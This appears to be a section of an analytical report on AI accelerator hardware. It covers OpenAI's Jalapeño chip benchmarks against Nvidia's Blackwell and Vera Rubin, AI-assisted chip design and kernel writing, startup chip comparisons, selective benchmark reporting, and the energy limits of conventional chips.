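OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares the chip with Nvidia's Blackwell systems on three open models. The tests used SemiAnalysis's InferenceX benchmark, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens, answers of about 1,000 tokens and no speculative decoding. Throughput includes both prompt and answer tokens.

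| Model | Nvidia system | Peak tokens per second per kilowatt, Jalapeño and Nvidia | Gain | Highest tokens per second for one user, Jalapeño and Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 and 44,960 | 1.9× | 1,459 and 535 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 and 11,781 | 1.7× | 700 and 169 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 and 11,862 | 1.5× | 694 and 182 |

OpenAI also reported that Jalapeño delivered 54 to 104 times Nvidia's throughput per kilowatt at equal interactivity. These figures are much less useful, because OpenAI made the comparison at the highest interactivity each Nvidia system could reach. On DeepSeek R1, the GB300 produced 118 tokens per second per kilowatt at that level, 1% of its peak, so an operator would hardly ever run it that way.

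The gains are per kilowatt of rated chip power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* points out that the GB300 is still faster per chip. OpenAI's figures imply that the GB300 is 20% faster on DeepSeek R1 and 30% faster on Kimi K2.5. Speed per chip matters less to OpenAI than speed per kilowatt, because electricity limits its data centres more than money or floor space does.

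Rated chip power excludes the rest of the machine. The 128 chips in a rack account for 90 kilowatts, but the rack and its companion rack of ordinary processors draw about 160. Jalapeño used no more than 550 watts in the tests, so its rating probably overstates its consumption, though Nvidia's ratings may do the same. SemiAnalysis made its own comparison using the total power each system draws from the grid, and Jalapeño still beat Blackwell at almost every speed, even though the Nvidia systems used speculative decoding and Jalapeño did not.

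The evidence is better than for most new chips, but OpenAI supplied all the numbers. Shan and colleagues watched the InferenceX runs in OpenAI's lab but did not run the full suite. They did confirm that Jalapeño scored about as well as Nvidia's chips on a set of school mathematics problems, so its speed did not come with an obvious loss of accuracy.

A larger gap is that nobody has published Jalapeño results for long agentic work. SemiAnalysis's AgentX test puts much more strain on the software that stores, reuses and moves caches, so a system that does well on single exchanges may do worse on it. The three models tested were also no longer the leading open models, and newer, larger models are harder to get running on a new chip. OpenAI says Jalapeño's lead was wider on its own frontier models, but it gave no figures.

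### Against Vera Rubin

Blackwell is a weak baseline for a chip that will enter service at the end of 2026. Nvidia's Vera Rubin also uses HBM4, taped out a month before Jalapeño and was starting to ship in August. Shan and colleagues therefore compared OpenAI's DeepSeek R1 results for Jalapeño with those CoreWeave published for Vera Rubin in July. Jalapeño produced more output tokens per second per megawatt. The two chips were about equal in tokens per dollar of total cost of ownership.

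Both sets of results came from early hardware with immature software, and neither is independent. Nvidia had not let SemiAnalysis test Rubin in the way OpenAI let it test Jalapeño. The comparison could easily change as either company improves its software.

Jalapeño tied with Vera Rubin on cost partly because OpenAI pays Broadcom's margin, which is lower than Nvidia's. If both suppliers had charged the same margin, Vera Rubin would probably have been cheaper per token in this test. But only Vera Rubin used speculative decoding, which Shan and colleagues expect to cut Jalapeño's cost per token by a factor of three to five once the chip supports it.

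That saving probably applies only to fast replies. According to ServeTheHome, OpenAI also compared Jalapeño with a GB300 that used speculative decoding, and Jalapeño's lead in peak throughput on DeepSeek R1 fell from 1.7 times to 1.5 times. This implies that speculative decoding raised the GB300's output at full load by only about 10%. Jalapeño may gain just as little from it in bulk work, where the arithmetic units are already busy.

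If speculative decoding made Jalapeño three to five times as fast for a single user, its speed on DeepSeek R1 would rise from 700 tokens per second to between 2,100 and 3,500. Those speeds fall between SemiAnalysis's estimates for Cerebras's CS-3 and CS-4 on frontier models, so OpenAI may soon own a chip that can do some of the work it now buys from Cerebras.

### Peak speed and use of the hardware

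The updated version of Jalapeño, called B0, has a peak speed of 13.4 petaflop/s in 4-bit arithmetic at 700 watts. A Rubin GPU has two compute dies, each with a peak of 17.5 petaflop/s at 900 to 1,150 watts, depending on how the operator sets the power limit. In trillions of operations per second for each watt, that gives

Jalapeño: 13,400 ÷ 700 = 19.1

Rubin at 900 W: 17,500 ÷ 900 = 19.4

Rubin at 1,150 W: 17,500 ÷ 1,150 = 15.2

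Jalapeño's peak arithmetic per watt is therefore between 0% and about 25% higher than Rubin's. OpenAI tested an earlier version, A0, which had about 20% less performance per watt than the later one, so the chip that beat Rubin probably had no advantage in peak arithmetic per watt. Most of its lead must come from keeping its arithmetic units busier.

Memory bandwidth explains part of this. Jalapeño reads 22 gigabytes per second per watt, about twice Rubin's 10 to 12 (about 22 terabytes per second at 1,800 to 2,300 watts), which helps directly in decode. The rest would have to come from shorter delays, which the memory slices and simplified network were meant to achieve.

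The 1.5- to 1.9-fold gains over Blackwell, by contrast, required a newer manufacturing process and a lower power limit, but not much better use of the arithmetic units. The GB300's peak is 15 petaflop/s at 1,400 watts, or 10.7 trillion operations per second per watt. Jalapeño's peak per watt is 1.8 times as high for B0 and about 1.4 times as high for A0. The measured gains over the GB300 at full load, 1.5 and 1.7 times, fall within that range.

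Jalapeño uses its hardware better than the GB300 when there are few users. On DeepSeek R1, it gave a single user 4.1 times the GB300's speed, although each Jalapeño chip has only 1.9 times the memory bandwidth. The remaining factor of about two must come from shorter delays or from spreading the model over more chips. TileRT's results on B200s suggest that some of this advantage is over Nvidia's conventional software rather than its hardware, and may not last.

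Jalapeño's efficiency also depends on using 4-bit numbers. Tom's Hardware gives its 8-bit peak as 3.4 petaflop/s, a quarter of its 4-bit peak, whereas Rubin's 8-bit peak is half its 4-bit peak. Jalapeño's 8-bit peak per watt is only about 50% to 65% of Rubin's. The DeepSeek and Kimi tests both used a 4-bit format. Jalapeño would be less suited to a model that needed more precision in its large matrix multiplications.

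### What AI contributed

OpenAI used its own models to shrink the chip's matrix units by 10% and its units for simpler parallel arithmetic by 8%. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026) summarises a Business Insider interview in which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the process. Engineers gave a model components they had already optimised, and it used large amounts of computing power to search for better settings. This took weeks off the schedule.

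These gains are useful but small compared with the other changes in accelerators. If the matrix units fill 30% of the chip and the simpler units 10%, the reductions would free about 4% of the area. If OpenAI filled that space with more arithmetic units, the gain would match about five weeks of progress in GPU performance per dollar at 49% a year.

AI may help more with the slow work of checking a design. According to Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware programme, said his team runs hundreds of agents overnight to verify the design, reduce its area and make signals arrive in time. The agents read logs, look for the causes of failures and try new settings. OpenAI also said it could make major changes up to the day it froze the circuit code.

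How much time this saved is uncertain. Futurum Group says 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out is considered fast for a leading accelerator. OpenAI took about a year by that count, so it saved perhaps 6 to 12 months. At the GPUs' rate of improvement, a chip that arrives that much earlier competes with GPUs that are 18% to 33% worse value. But Brockman credited the model with saving only weeks. Broadcom's experience, a large budget and a customer that knew exactly what it wanted probably explain much of the remaining savings. Google's first TPU took only 15 months without such tools, though that chip was far simpler.

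AI has also done little so far to shorten the steps after tape-out. Factories still need months to make the first chips, engineers have to test them, and suppliers have to provide enough memory and packaging. Jalapeño will take about two years to go from tape-out to most of its first volume production, so faster design shortens less than half of the project. Nvidia can use similar tools, so a general speed-up would not necessarily help startups catch up.

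### Software written by AI

AI's more important contribution may be to software, where Graphcore and Intel struggled. Every new type of model needs new kernels, the small programs that carry out its main operations on a particular chip. Some of Jalapeño's kernels run to about 3,000 lines. Engineers wrote many of the early ones with AI assistance, and Codex later wrote kernels with much less help. OpenAI had no kernels for DeepSeek's form of attention until it prepared for the benchmark, when Codex wrote them without any work from OpenAI's kernel engineers.

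OpenAI says it brought the three open models to high performance within two months. On selected parts of GPT-OSS, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those by human experts, though the gain for the whole model would be smaller. During SemiAnalysis's tests, throughput at some speeds more than doubled in less than two weeks.

Shan and colleagues conclude that Nvidia's advantage from CUDA is "potentially dead", but TechInsights still considers immature software Jalapeño's weak point. The three models are good evidence that AI can quickly write fast kernels for a new chip, but much weaker evidence about the software that schedules thousands of long conversations, recovers from failures and manages caches over months of use. OpenAI also had unlimited access to its own best models and to the engineers who designed the chip. A startup would have to pay for the models, but coding agents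 this good could still save it much of the work that once required a large software team.

### Deployment

OpenAI's original agreement with Broadcom was for 10 gigawatts of accelerators and networking, with racks arriving from the second half of 2026 until 2029, according to Converge Digest's *OpenAI deepens chip ambitions with Broadcom deal on custom accelerators*. In August, OpenAI planned to have a limited number of systems in place by the end of 2026. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026) reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said in early September that shipments had begun and that OpenAI should deploy 1.3 gigawatts in 2027. Shan and colleagues expected production to increase gradually during 2027, with most of the chips arriving near the end of the year. As of early December 2026, OpenAI had apparently not announced that Jalapeño was serving customers.

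Every 128 Jalapeños draw 160 kilowatts, so 1.3 gigawatts would power about a million of them. Their combined peak 8-bit performance would equal that of about 1.8 million H100s, slightly less than that of the TPUs Google received in the third quarter of 2026 alone. By this measure, which understates the chips' 4-bit performance, a successful new team is still far behind the largest custom chip programme.

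Tan also said that Jalapeño could run frontier models at half the cost of a GPU. He has an obvious interest in the claim, but it fits SemiAnalysis's data if he meant a Blackwell GPU. Jalapeño roughly matches Vera Rubin, whose tokens cost a third to two-thirds as much as those of the Blackwell-based GB200.

Outside buyers will not get this price any time soon. Ho told Axios that OpenAI needed the chips so badly that it could not imagine when it could sell them (*OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*). A month later, the company left open a wider release, according to Roach (2026) in *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use*. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference* reports that Microsoft may buy 40% of the chips. These would presumably go to data centres that serve OpenAI's models.

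OpenAI still buys chips from Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras. Its finance chief, Friar (2026), writes in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that a credible choice of suppliers helps the company keep prices down. A second generation of the chip is well into development, and it will be a better test of whether AI has shortened the design cycle, since OpenAI already has the team and much of the software.

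## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Most of the chips in the seven cases beat the GPUs of their day at something, though usually by less than their makers claimed. The table pairs one prominent claim from each case with the closest independent figure.

| Case | Main source of the gain | Claimed gain | Independent figure | Compared with | Volume reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
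| Nvidia's GPUs | Matrix units, shorter numbers | 1,000× the speed in eight years | 37× the peak performance per dollar in nine years | P100 | Over 90% of data-centre GPUs |
| Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium | Systolic arrays, lower supplier margins | 14–16× per watt (first TPU) | 3.3× (TPU v6e) and 2.5× (Trainium2) the peak performance per dollar | K80 for the claim, GB200 for the figures | Millions of chips |
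| Graphcore's GC200 | SRAM beside each core | 2.5× the peak speed per dollar | 1.6× the measured speed per dollar on ResNet-50 | A100 | Revenue worth about 330 chips in 2022 |
| Groq | SRAM, fixed schedule | 10× the speed at a tenth of the cost | 3.3× the speed, no reliable figure for cost | H100 | Unknown |
| Cerebras | A whole wafer of SRAM | 16× the speed | 4.4× the speed | Best GPU service for the claim, H100 for the figure | A 750-megawatt contract |
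| Etched, Taalas | Fewer functions, weights built into the wiring | 20× the throughput (Etched), 73× the speed (Taalas) | None | H100 and H200 | First racks, a public demonstration |
| OpenAI's Jalapeño | Newer process, short memory paths | 1.5–1.9× per kilowatt | Same figures, in runs that SemiAnalysis watched | GB200 and GB300 | Volume production due in 2027 |

*The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the speeds given for Groq and Cerebras. Cerebras's 16-fold figure also came from an outside test, but one that compared Cerebras with a cloud service, which probably shared each GPU among many users. The figures for Nvidia, Google and Amazon are calculated from peak speed and price. Nvidia's profit margin probably accounts for a factor of about two in the figures for Google and Amazon.

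The size of a chip's performance gain is a poor guide to how many are sold or installed. Graphcore had the clearest measured performance gain per dollar of any startup but sold almost nothing. Amazon has installed more than a million Trainium2 chips, even though they are slower than H100s. Google, Amazon and OpenAI each designed chips for their own large-scale use. Cerebras had few customers until OpenAI became a large one.

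### Gains that come once and gains that recur

Some of these gains come only once. A company can remove unneeded circuits, cut numerical precision from 32 bits to 4 or stop paying Nvidia's margin, but it can't repeat those steps on its next chip.

A one-time gain raises the level of efficiency without changing how fast it grows. If GPUs start at a performance per dollar of P and improve at a rate g each year, a rival design that is G times as good and improves at the same rate has

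performance per dollar after t years = G × P × (1 + g)^t

Dividing one year's figure by the previous year's cancels G and leaves 1 + g. At the GPUs' rate of 49% a year, a threefold gain equals about two years and nine months of ordinary progress. If the gain arrives within a three-year period, it raises average growth over those years from 49% to 115% a year. Over ten years, it raises the average to only 66%.

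Manufacturing processes, memory, packaging and software can improve repeatedly, but at very different rates. Better manufacturing contributed a factor of 3 between Nvidia's K20X and B200, or about 10% a year. Memory has improved faster. An H100 reads its HBM at 3.35 terabytes per second, and a Rubin GPU, four years newer, reads at about 22. That is growth of 60% a year per chip, though far less per dollar. Packaging let Nvidia put two large pieces of silicon in each B200, and later chips could hold more.

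Software gains can be large and quick. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports that Nvidia's GB300 system became 2.7 times as fast on one DeepSeek-R1 test in six months, with no change to the hardware. But better software mostly brings a chip closer to its existing peak speed. A chip running at 25% of its peak can become at most four times as fast this way, and engineers have to start again with each new chip and each new kind of model.

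Recurring gains rarely give a startup a lead, because Nvidia can buy the same manufacturing, memory and packaging. According to damnang2, who writes a newsletter about the chip industry, Nvidia takes most of the capacity for the advanced packaging that HBM requires. A startup's lead therefore has to come mainly from one-time gains, which Nvidia can often copy.

The growth in Nvidia's chip performance has also depended heavily on one-time gains, mainly from using numbers with fewer bits and instructions that each perform more operations. These gains came often enough to look like steady growth. Performance will keep growing at the same rate only if designers keep finding new ones.

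### Which startups take part in benchmarks

Groq, SambaNova and Cerebras have not taken part in MLPerf, as the newsletter 10 Years From Now observed. Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, told ServeTheHome around 2020 that the company was focusing on customer trials instead. AIwire (2022) called Cerebras perhaps the most notable absentee from that year's training round, and Cerebras was still absent from the April 2026 inference round. InferenceX doesn't cover any startup's chips either.

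Other startups did submit results. Graphcore and Intel's Habana took part in several training rounds. Biren and Sapeon joined the inference tests in 2022, and Gwennap reported in *Hopper, Startups Debut MLPerf Scores* that Biren's chip was the only one besides the H100 to beat Nvidia's A100. Rebellions, Moffett, NEUCHIPS and SiMa submitted in the round announced in April 2023 (MLCommons, 2023). Untether AI followed in August 2024, according to insideHPC's *Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Google Debut Chips in MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2024). But when MLCommons first demonstrated MLPerf Endpoints in March 2026, its *Benchmark Suite Results* listed submissions from AMD, Intel, Google, Krai and Nvidia, and none from a chip startup.

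A startup can have good reasons to stay out of benchmarks. A 2021 article from SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, argued that small companies gain more from helping their customers than from tuning software for a benchmark. Taking part can also backfire. After Graphcore's first results in 2021, The Next Platform saw notable advantages in price and performance, but SemiAnalysis' *Graphcore Looks Like A Complete Failure In Machine Learning Training Performance* (2021) drew the opposite conclusion, because Graphcore had to sell twice as much silicon as Nvidia for almost the same price.

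*10 Years From Now* speculates that MLPerf results helped Habana find a buyer, because rivals check one another's submissions and this checking does part of a buyer's research. A chip's absence from MLPerf is therefore weak evidence that it is bad. But without results, outsiders can't check the company's claims about cost and energy, which matter most for the growth of computing power.

Google is also selective. It submitted no results for its Ironwood TPU to the April 2026 inference round, but Google (2026) published Ironwood training results in November. In *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, Koparkar (2026) wrote that only Nvidia's platform had a result on every test in that training round. MLCommons (2026) planned to let companies submit reviewed results to MLPerf Endpoints at any time, starting with a few results and adding more as their software improves.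 That should make it easier for small companies to take part.

### Academic tests of several accelerators

Golden and colleagues, from Harvard and Meta, ran the broadest recent comparison. They had direct access to one Cerebras CS-3, a rack of 72 Groq chips, a SambaNova system, Intel's first Gaudi chip, a Google TPU, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. On Llama 3.1 8B with a small batch, Cerebras produced tokens 4.4 times as fast as the H100, Groq 3.3 times and SambaNova 2.1 times.

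These results support the claim that chips with a lot of SRAM are faster for one user, but not that they are ten or more times faster. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Golden and colleagues could test Groq's and SambaNova's speeds only through online services, where they couldn't control the set-up, and because the H100 was nearly four years old by the time they published. damnang2 gives a smaller lead over a newer GPU system. On Llama 4 Maverick, Cerebras reached 2,522 tokens per second for each user, 2.4 times the 1,038 that Nvidia published for a server with B200s.

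The GPUs lost less efficiency when demand was uneven. An idle CS-3 drew 80% of its maximum power, compared with 40% for SambaNova's system, 30% for Gaudi and 20% for the Nvidia and AMD GPUs. At those rates, a CS-3 that is busy a third of the time uses about 2.6 times as much energy per token as one that is always busy. For an H100, which draws 50% to 60% of its maximum power during decode, the increase is to about 1.7 times. Golden and colleagues found that a CS-3 had to be busy 34% of the time to match the energy per token of 32 H100s.

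They also modelled larger batches, which they could not test on every machine. For Llama 3.1 70B with long prompts, Cerebras offered the best combination of speed and energy use at small batches, but SambaNova, AMD, Nvidia and Google did better at large ones. Groq looked competitive in decode only if the modelling excluded the time needed to exchange data between chips.

The model probably overstates Cerebras's performance in prefill. Golden and colleagues used the wafer's advertised peak speed, which includes an eightfold gain from sparsity, but used the H100's peak speed without sparsity. They concluded that a CS-3 needs 0.54 times as much power as H100s with the same peak speed. Dividing the wafer's peak by eight to remove the sparsity gain raises this ratio to about 4.3.

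Golden and colleagues reported that moving data 161 millimetres across the wafer took about 34,000 times less energy per byte than sending it between H100s. This figure also needs checking, because the paper's formula for energy divides power by time instead of multiplying them. If they used the formula as printed, the figure is wrong, though the wafer should still have a large advantage over links between separate chips.

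The tests also showed that some of these machines are hard for outsiders to use. Getting a Llama model to run on nine Groq racks took about a year and a half of coordination, and only versions that Groq's engineers had compiled by hand worked. Preparing a model for Groq's chips could take more than an hour. Thirteen versions of Groq's software, released over six months, made no measurable difference to speed, so the startup was not catching up through software the way Nvidia often does.

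In training, specialised chips have not used an unusually large share of their peak speed. Hu and colleagues found that Cerebras's second wafer reached about 20% of its peak, SambaNova's chip 18% and Graphcore's 41%. In 2018, Amodei and Hernandez usually assumed 33% for GPUs. Hu and colleagues used different models and settings for each system, and declined to rank them because a fair comparison was too difficult.

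### How selective reporting inflates gains

Companies can exaggerate a gain even if every number they publish is accurate. Suppose a new chip is no faster than a GPU on average, but its results vary from test to test, with two-thirds falling between half and twice the GPU's speed. If the company runs ten tests and publishes only the best, it will typically report that its chip is about three times as fast as the GPU.

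The choice of comparison chip has a similar effect. In the April 2026 inference round, The Decoder's figures put AMD's MI355X at 82% to 119% of an Nvidia system's speed, depending on the test and whether the Nvidia chip was the B200 or the newer B300. AMD submitted no results for DeepSeek-R1, one of the models on which Nvidia was strongest. It submitted results for that model in September and finished first, but HardverFokusz.hu reports that AMD used 512 GPUs while Nvidia's GB300 and GB200 systems had 288.

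Choosing a favourable speed per user can inflate a gain even more. Vera Rubin's gain over its predecessor was about twofold in MLPerf's autumn 2026 inference round and up to twofold in training, but more than tenfold per kilowatt on MLPerf Endpoints. According to NVIDIA, the last figure is for the Kimi K3 model with a minimum of 50 tokens per second for each user.

| | Vera Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
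| GPUs | 32 | 48 |
| Requests served at once | 1,024 | 48 |
| Total tokens per second | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Power | 100.9 kW | 60 kW |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 410 | 37 |

The ratio is 11 to 1, but at this minimum speed the GB300 system handled only one request per GPU, so it got almost no benefit from batching. A customer who could accept slower replies would probably see a much smaller gain. The Decoder adds that Nvidia pushed for MLPerf Endpoints, a type of test suited to Vera Rubin. The test is also closer to how AI agents work than older tests are, so the result is still useful to a buyer who runs agents at that speed.

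If a startup publishes only its own comparisons, users can reasonably expect a much smaller gain in ordinary use than it claims. Graphcore's measured gain was about two-thirds of the claimed one, and Groq's measured speed advantage was about a third of the claimed one. Two cases are too few for a general rule, and OpenAI's claim of 1.5 to 1.9 times at full load has held up better so far.

### SambaNova, Tenstorrent, d-Matrix and MatX

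Four other startups have raised large sums, but their cases are less well documented than those above. The table shows where they stood in early July 2026. Most of the information comes from damnang2, who relied largely on the companies' own statements.

| Company | Design | Position in early July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SambaNova | SRAM, HBM and ordinary memory in three tiers, for switching quickly between models | Reportedly seeking money at a $10 billion valuation, after Intel's $1.6 billion offer fell through in late 2025 |
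| Tenstorrent | Programmable cores with GDDR6, the memory used in graphics cards | Selling systems and design licences; Qualcomm reportedly in talks to buy it for $8–10 billion |
| d-Matrix | Arithmetic inside the SRAM, plus 256 GB of the memory used in phones and laptops | Began mass production of its Corsair chip in June |
| MatX | SRAM and HBM, for both training and inference | Raised $500 million in February; few technical details and no convincing benchmarks |

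All four were still independent at that point. The talks over Tenstorrent and SambaNova's funding may have ended since, so readers can't tell from the table who owns the companies in December 2026.

Tenstorrent and d-Matrix avoid HBM, so they also don't have to compete with Nvidia for advanced packaging. That could let them add to the world's supply of chips even if each chip is no more efficient than a GPU. But cheaper memory is slower, so they must use their SRAM well to keep up in decode.

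The valuations are better evidence of demand than of efficiency. SambaNova's reported $10 billion valuation would be more than four times its implied valuation of about $2.2 billion in February, four months earlier. *After Nvidia’s Groq deal, meet the other AI chip startups* (Goldman, 2026) reports that d-Matrix's chief executive, Sid Sheth, saw Nvidia's Groq agreement as proof that the approach works. Matt Murphy, an investor at Menlo Ventures, was more cautious and pointed out that chips need a lot of capital, take years to develop and have unpredictable results.

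### Whether competition has changed Nvidia

Startups that sell few chips could still raise the world's computing power by pushing Nvidia to make better or cheaper ones. The best evidence of this is that Nvidia licensed Groq's design and later became Cerebras's partner. It probably wouldn't have done either if it thought GPUs alone were the best way to produce very fast replies. But the Groq agreement also removed a rival, so Nvidia may have been paying partly to reduce competition.

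The evidence is weaker for Nvidia's earlier designs. Nvidia introduced Tensor Cores in 2017, the year Google published its first TPU results. A large chip takes years to design, so those results came too late to inspire Tensor Cores. Nvidia may have known about Google's project earlier, or it may have seen that its customers were multiplying a lot of matrices.

SemiAnalysis claims that OpenAI saved about 30% by threatening to use TPUs, which suggests that competition from rival chips can get a large buyer a discount. But Epoch AI still assumes a gross margin of 75% to 80% on Blackwell, which Nvidia could not keep under strong price pressure. Both can be true if only a few very large customers have a credible alternative. Nvidia doesn't publish its discounts, so nobody outside the industry can calculate the average effect.

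Nvidia has released an entirely new generation of chips every two years, in 2020, 2022, 2024 (the Blackwell B200) and 2026 (Rubin). Its pace seems to have quickened because the B300 came out in 2025, but that was an improved Blackwell chip.

Performance per dollar didn't clearly accelerate either, since its growth from 2023 to 2025 was about the same as its nine-year average. Competition may still have had an effect, because growth might otherwise have slowed as the easy gains from shorter number formats ran out. But Nvidia's soaring revenue also gave it more to spend on design, with or without rivals. There is no comparable market without challengers that could help separate these explanations.

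Competition can also add less computing power than it appears to. When packaging and HBM are scarce, a rival's chip may use capacity that Nvidia would otherwise have bought. Total computing power then grows only by the difference between what the two chips provide, unless the extra demand leads suppliers to build more factories.

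## Physical limits and unconventional designs

Performance per watt cannot grow by 30% to 40% a year forever, because switching a transistor or sending a signal along a wire takes some minimum amount of energy. The further today's chips are from that minimum, the longer the trend could last and the more a startup could gain from an unusual design.

### Where the energy goes

Moving a number usually takes far more energy than calculating with it. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives rough energy figures for chips made with CMOS, the standard transistor technology. The table converts the paper's per-bit figures to energy per 16-bit number.

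| Step | Energy (picojoules) |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | 0.15 |
| Moving a 16-bit number across the chip | 9.6 |
| Reading a 16-bit number from external memory | 80 |
| Sending a 16-bit number to another chip | 16–160 |

Reading one number from external memory therefore uses about as much energy as 530 operations. These figures are only illustrative, and Dally's older figure for external memory is four times as high per bit.

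The difference comes from the length of the wires. Charging a wire takes energy in proportion to its length, and the capacitance of a centimetre of wire stayed at about 2 picofarads from 2007 to 2022. The energy needed for arithmetic fell as transistors shrank, because its wires are very short. The distance across a large chip, or to the memory beside it, hardly changed.

The share of energy a chip spends reading memory depends on how often it uses each number it reads. In decode with 16-bit weights, reading a weight takes 80 picojoules, while the two operations that use it for each token take 0.3 picojoules together. Reading and computing use equal energy when one read serves about 270 tokens. Prefill easily exceeds that number, but decode often falls far short of it.

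Even at full speed, arithmetic uses only a small part of a chip's energy. An H100 uses 700 watts to do 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 0.71 picojoules per operation. If arithmetic accounts for 0.15 picojoules of that, reducing its share to zero would raise the chip's efficiency by only 27%.

Designers once hoped to avoid most reads from off-chip memory by compressing networks. singularitykchen (2020), in notes on the paper *Domain-Specific Hardware*, describes a method that shrank networks' weights 30-fold. Most networks of the time then fit in on-chip memory, which takes about a hundredth as much energy to read. Today's leading models are much too large to fit on one chip, so Groq and Cerebras spread them over many chips.

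### How far conventional chips can go

Ho and colleagues estimated the lowest energy that a conventional digital chip could need for one 4-bit operation. They added the energy of the transistors to that of the wires:

energy per operation = (switches × energy per switch) + (wires × wire length × capacitance per metre × voltage²)

For each quantity, they chose a range that an ideal future chip might achieve.

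| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | About 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit |
| Switches per operation, and wires charged | 30 to 3,000 | A minimal 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which a tenth switch; the upper end allows for control circuits |
| Wire length per transistor | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | About 240 today |
| Wire capacitance | 0.2 to 2 picofarads per centimetre | About 2 today |
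| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | About 0.7 today |

The Landauer limit is the least heat that erasing one bit can release, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A practical switch needs more energy than that, or thermal noise would flip bits too often.

The logarithmic midpoints of the ranges give about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules for the transistors and slightly more for the wires, which would allow about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues drew random values from all the ranges many times and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵. Their estimate is lower because the larger of the two energies dominates in each draw. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction.

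To compare this limit with the H100, Ho and colleagues assumed that an operation's energy grows with the square of the number of bits. A 16-bit operation would then need 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, and the H100's energy efficiency could improve 207-fold before reaching the limit.

The table repeats the comparison for Nvidia's Rubin. XPU.pub's *Tensordyne Napier Slashes Costs and Boosts Token Rates* lists Rubin's peak as 17,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second at about 1,800 watts. Its 4-bit peak is twice as high, and its 16-bit peak is about 4,000 trillion.

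| Number format | Estimated limit (trillion operations per joule) | Rubin (trillion operations per joule) | Room for improvement | Years at 40% a year | Years at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 4,700 | 19.4 | 242× | 16 | 21 |
| 8-bit | 1,175 | 9.7 | 121× | 14 | 18 |
| 16-bit | 294 | 2.2 | 132× | 15 | 19 |

Rubin's successors would reach the limit between about 2040 and 2043 if they improved by 40% a year. One standard deviation moves that date by about five years either way. Comparing the 4-bit limit with Rubin's 16-bit speed would wrongly add eight years to the estimate.

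Growth will probably slow well before then. Ho and colleagues cite the chip industry's 2022 roadmap, which projected 0.6 volts and a reduction in transistor spacing from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. If wires shorten in proportion, these changes would cut wire energy by a factor of 1.7. Growth of 40% a year from 2026 to 2037 would amount to a factor of about 40, so nearly all of it would have to come from better design or from changes not included in the roadmap.

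Wire energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so the potential savings depend heavily on how low the voltage can go. One group of researchers found that small circuits used the least energy at about 0.2 volts, which would cut wire energy by a factor of 12 compared with 0.7 volts. Another group argued that practical chips need at least 0.5 volts, which would cut it only by a factor of two. Lower voltage also makes transistors slower, a tradeoff Etched accepts in its new chip.

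The estimate also assumes that wires inside the arithmetic units are typical of the whole chip, so it largely leaves out memory. At today's 5 picojoules per bit, reading a 4-bit weight from external memory takes 20 picojoules. At the estimated limit, the two operations that use the weight for each token would take 0.0004 picojoules. Each weight would have to be used for about 47,000 tokens per read before the arithmetic used as much energy as the read. Decode will therefore gain little from better arithmetic unless memory improves too.

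Energy also limits performance per dollar. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 bought for $30,000 in 2023 would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Even if such chips became free, the total cost of buying and running one would fall only 11-fold.

### The accelerator wall

Physics leaves room for improvement, but specialisation may run out sooner. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, separated the gains that came from more and better transistors from those that came from using transistors well. They used data on 1,612 ordinary processors and 1,001 GPUs to predict a chip's physical potential from its manufacturing process, size, clock speed and power. They then calculated

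gain from specialisation = total gain ÷ gain in physical potential

Chips built for Bitcoin mining became 510 times as fast per square millimetre. Their physical potential rose 307-fold, so specialisation accounts for a factor of only 1.7.

| Application | Total gain in speed | Gain from specialisation | Projected further gain in energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining chips | 510× | 1.7× | 1.4–5× |
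| Video decoding chips | 64× | Less than 1× for the fastest | 1.2–14× |
| Graphics on GPUs | 13–16× | 1.0–1.6× | 1.4–1.7× |
| Image recognition on reprogrammable chips | 9–24× | Up to 6× | 2.7–3.5× |

Switching to a new type of chip brought a large one-time gain in Bitcoin mining. The best mining chips were about 600,000 times as fast per square millimetre as an ordinary processor, but most of the later progress in mining chips came from better transistors. Fuchs and Wentzlaff concluded that specialised chips would nearly stop improving once transistors did. A SIGARCH article explains that Bitcoin miners all perform the same fixed calculation, so designers soon run out of ways to improve on a reasonable design.

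Neural networks have given designers much more freedom, mainly because they tolerate imprecise numbers. Fuchs and Wentzlaff's formula gives about 5 billion transistors for a large chip made on the 28-nanometre process of Nvidia's K20X. The H100 has 80 billion, and better manufacturing also let it run up to 2.5 times as fast, so its physical potential is up to 40 times as high. Dividing Dally's thousandfold gain in peak speed by 40 leaves a factor of about 25 for specialisation, far more than in any of the older applications. Using fewer bits per number could account for most of that factor.

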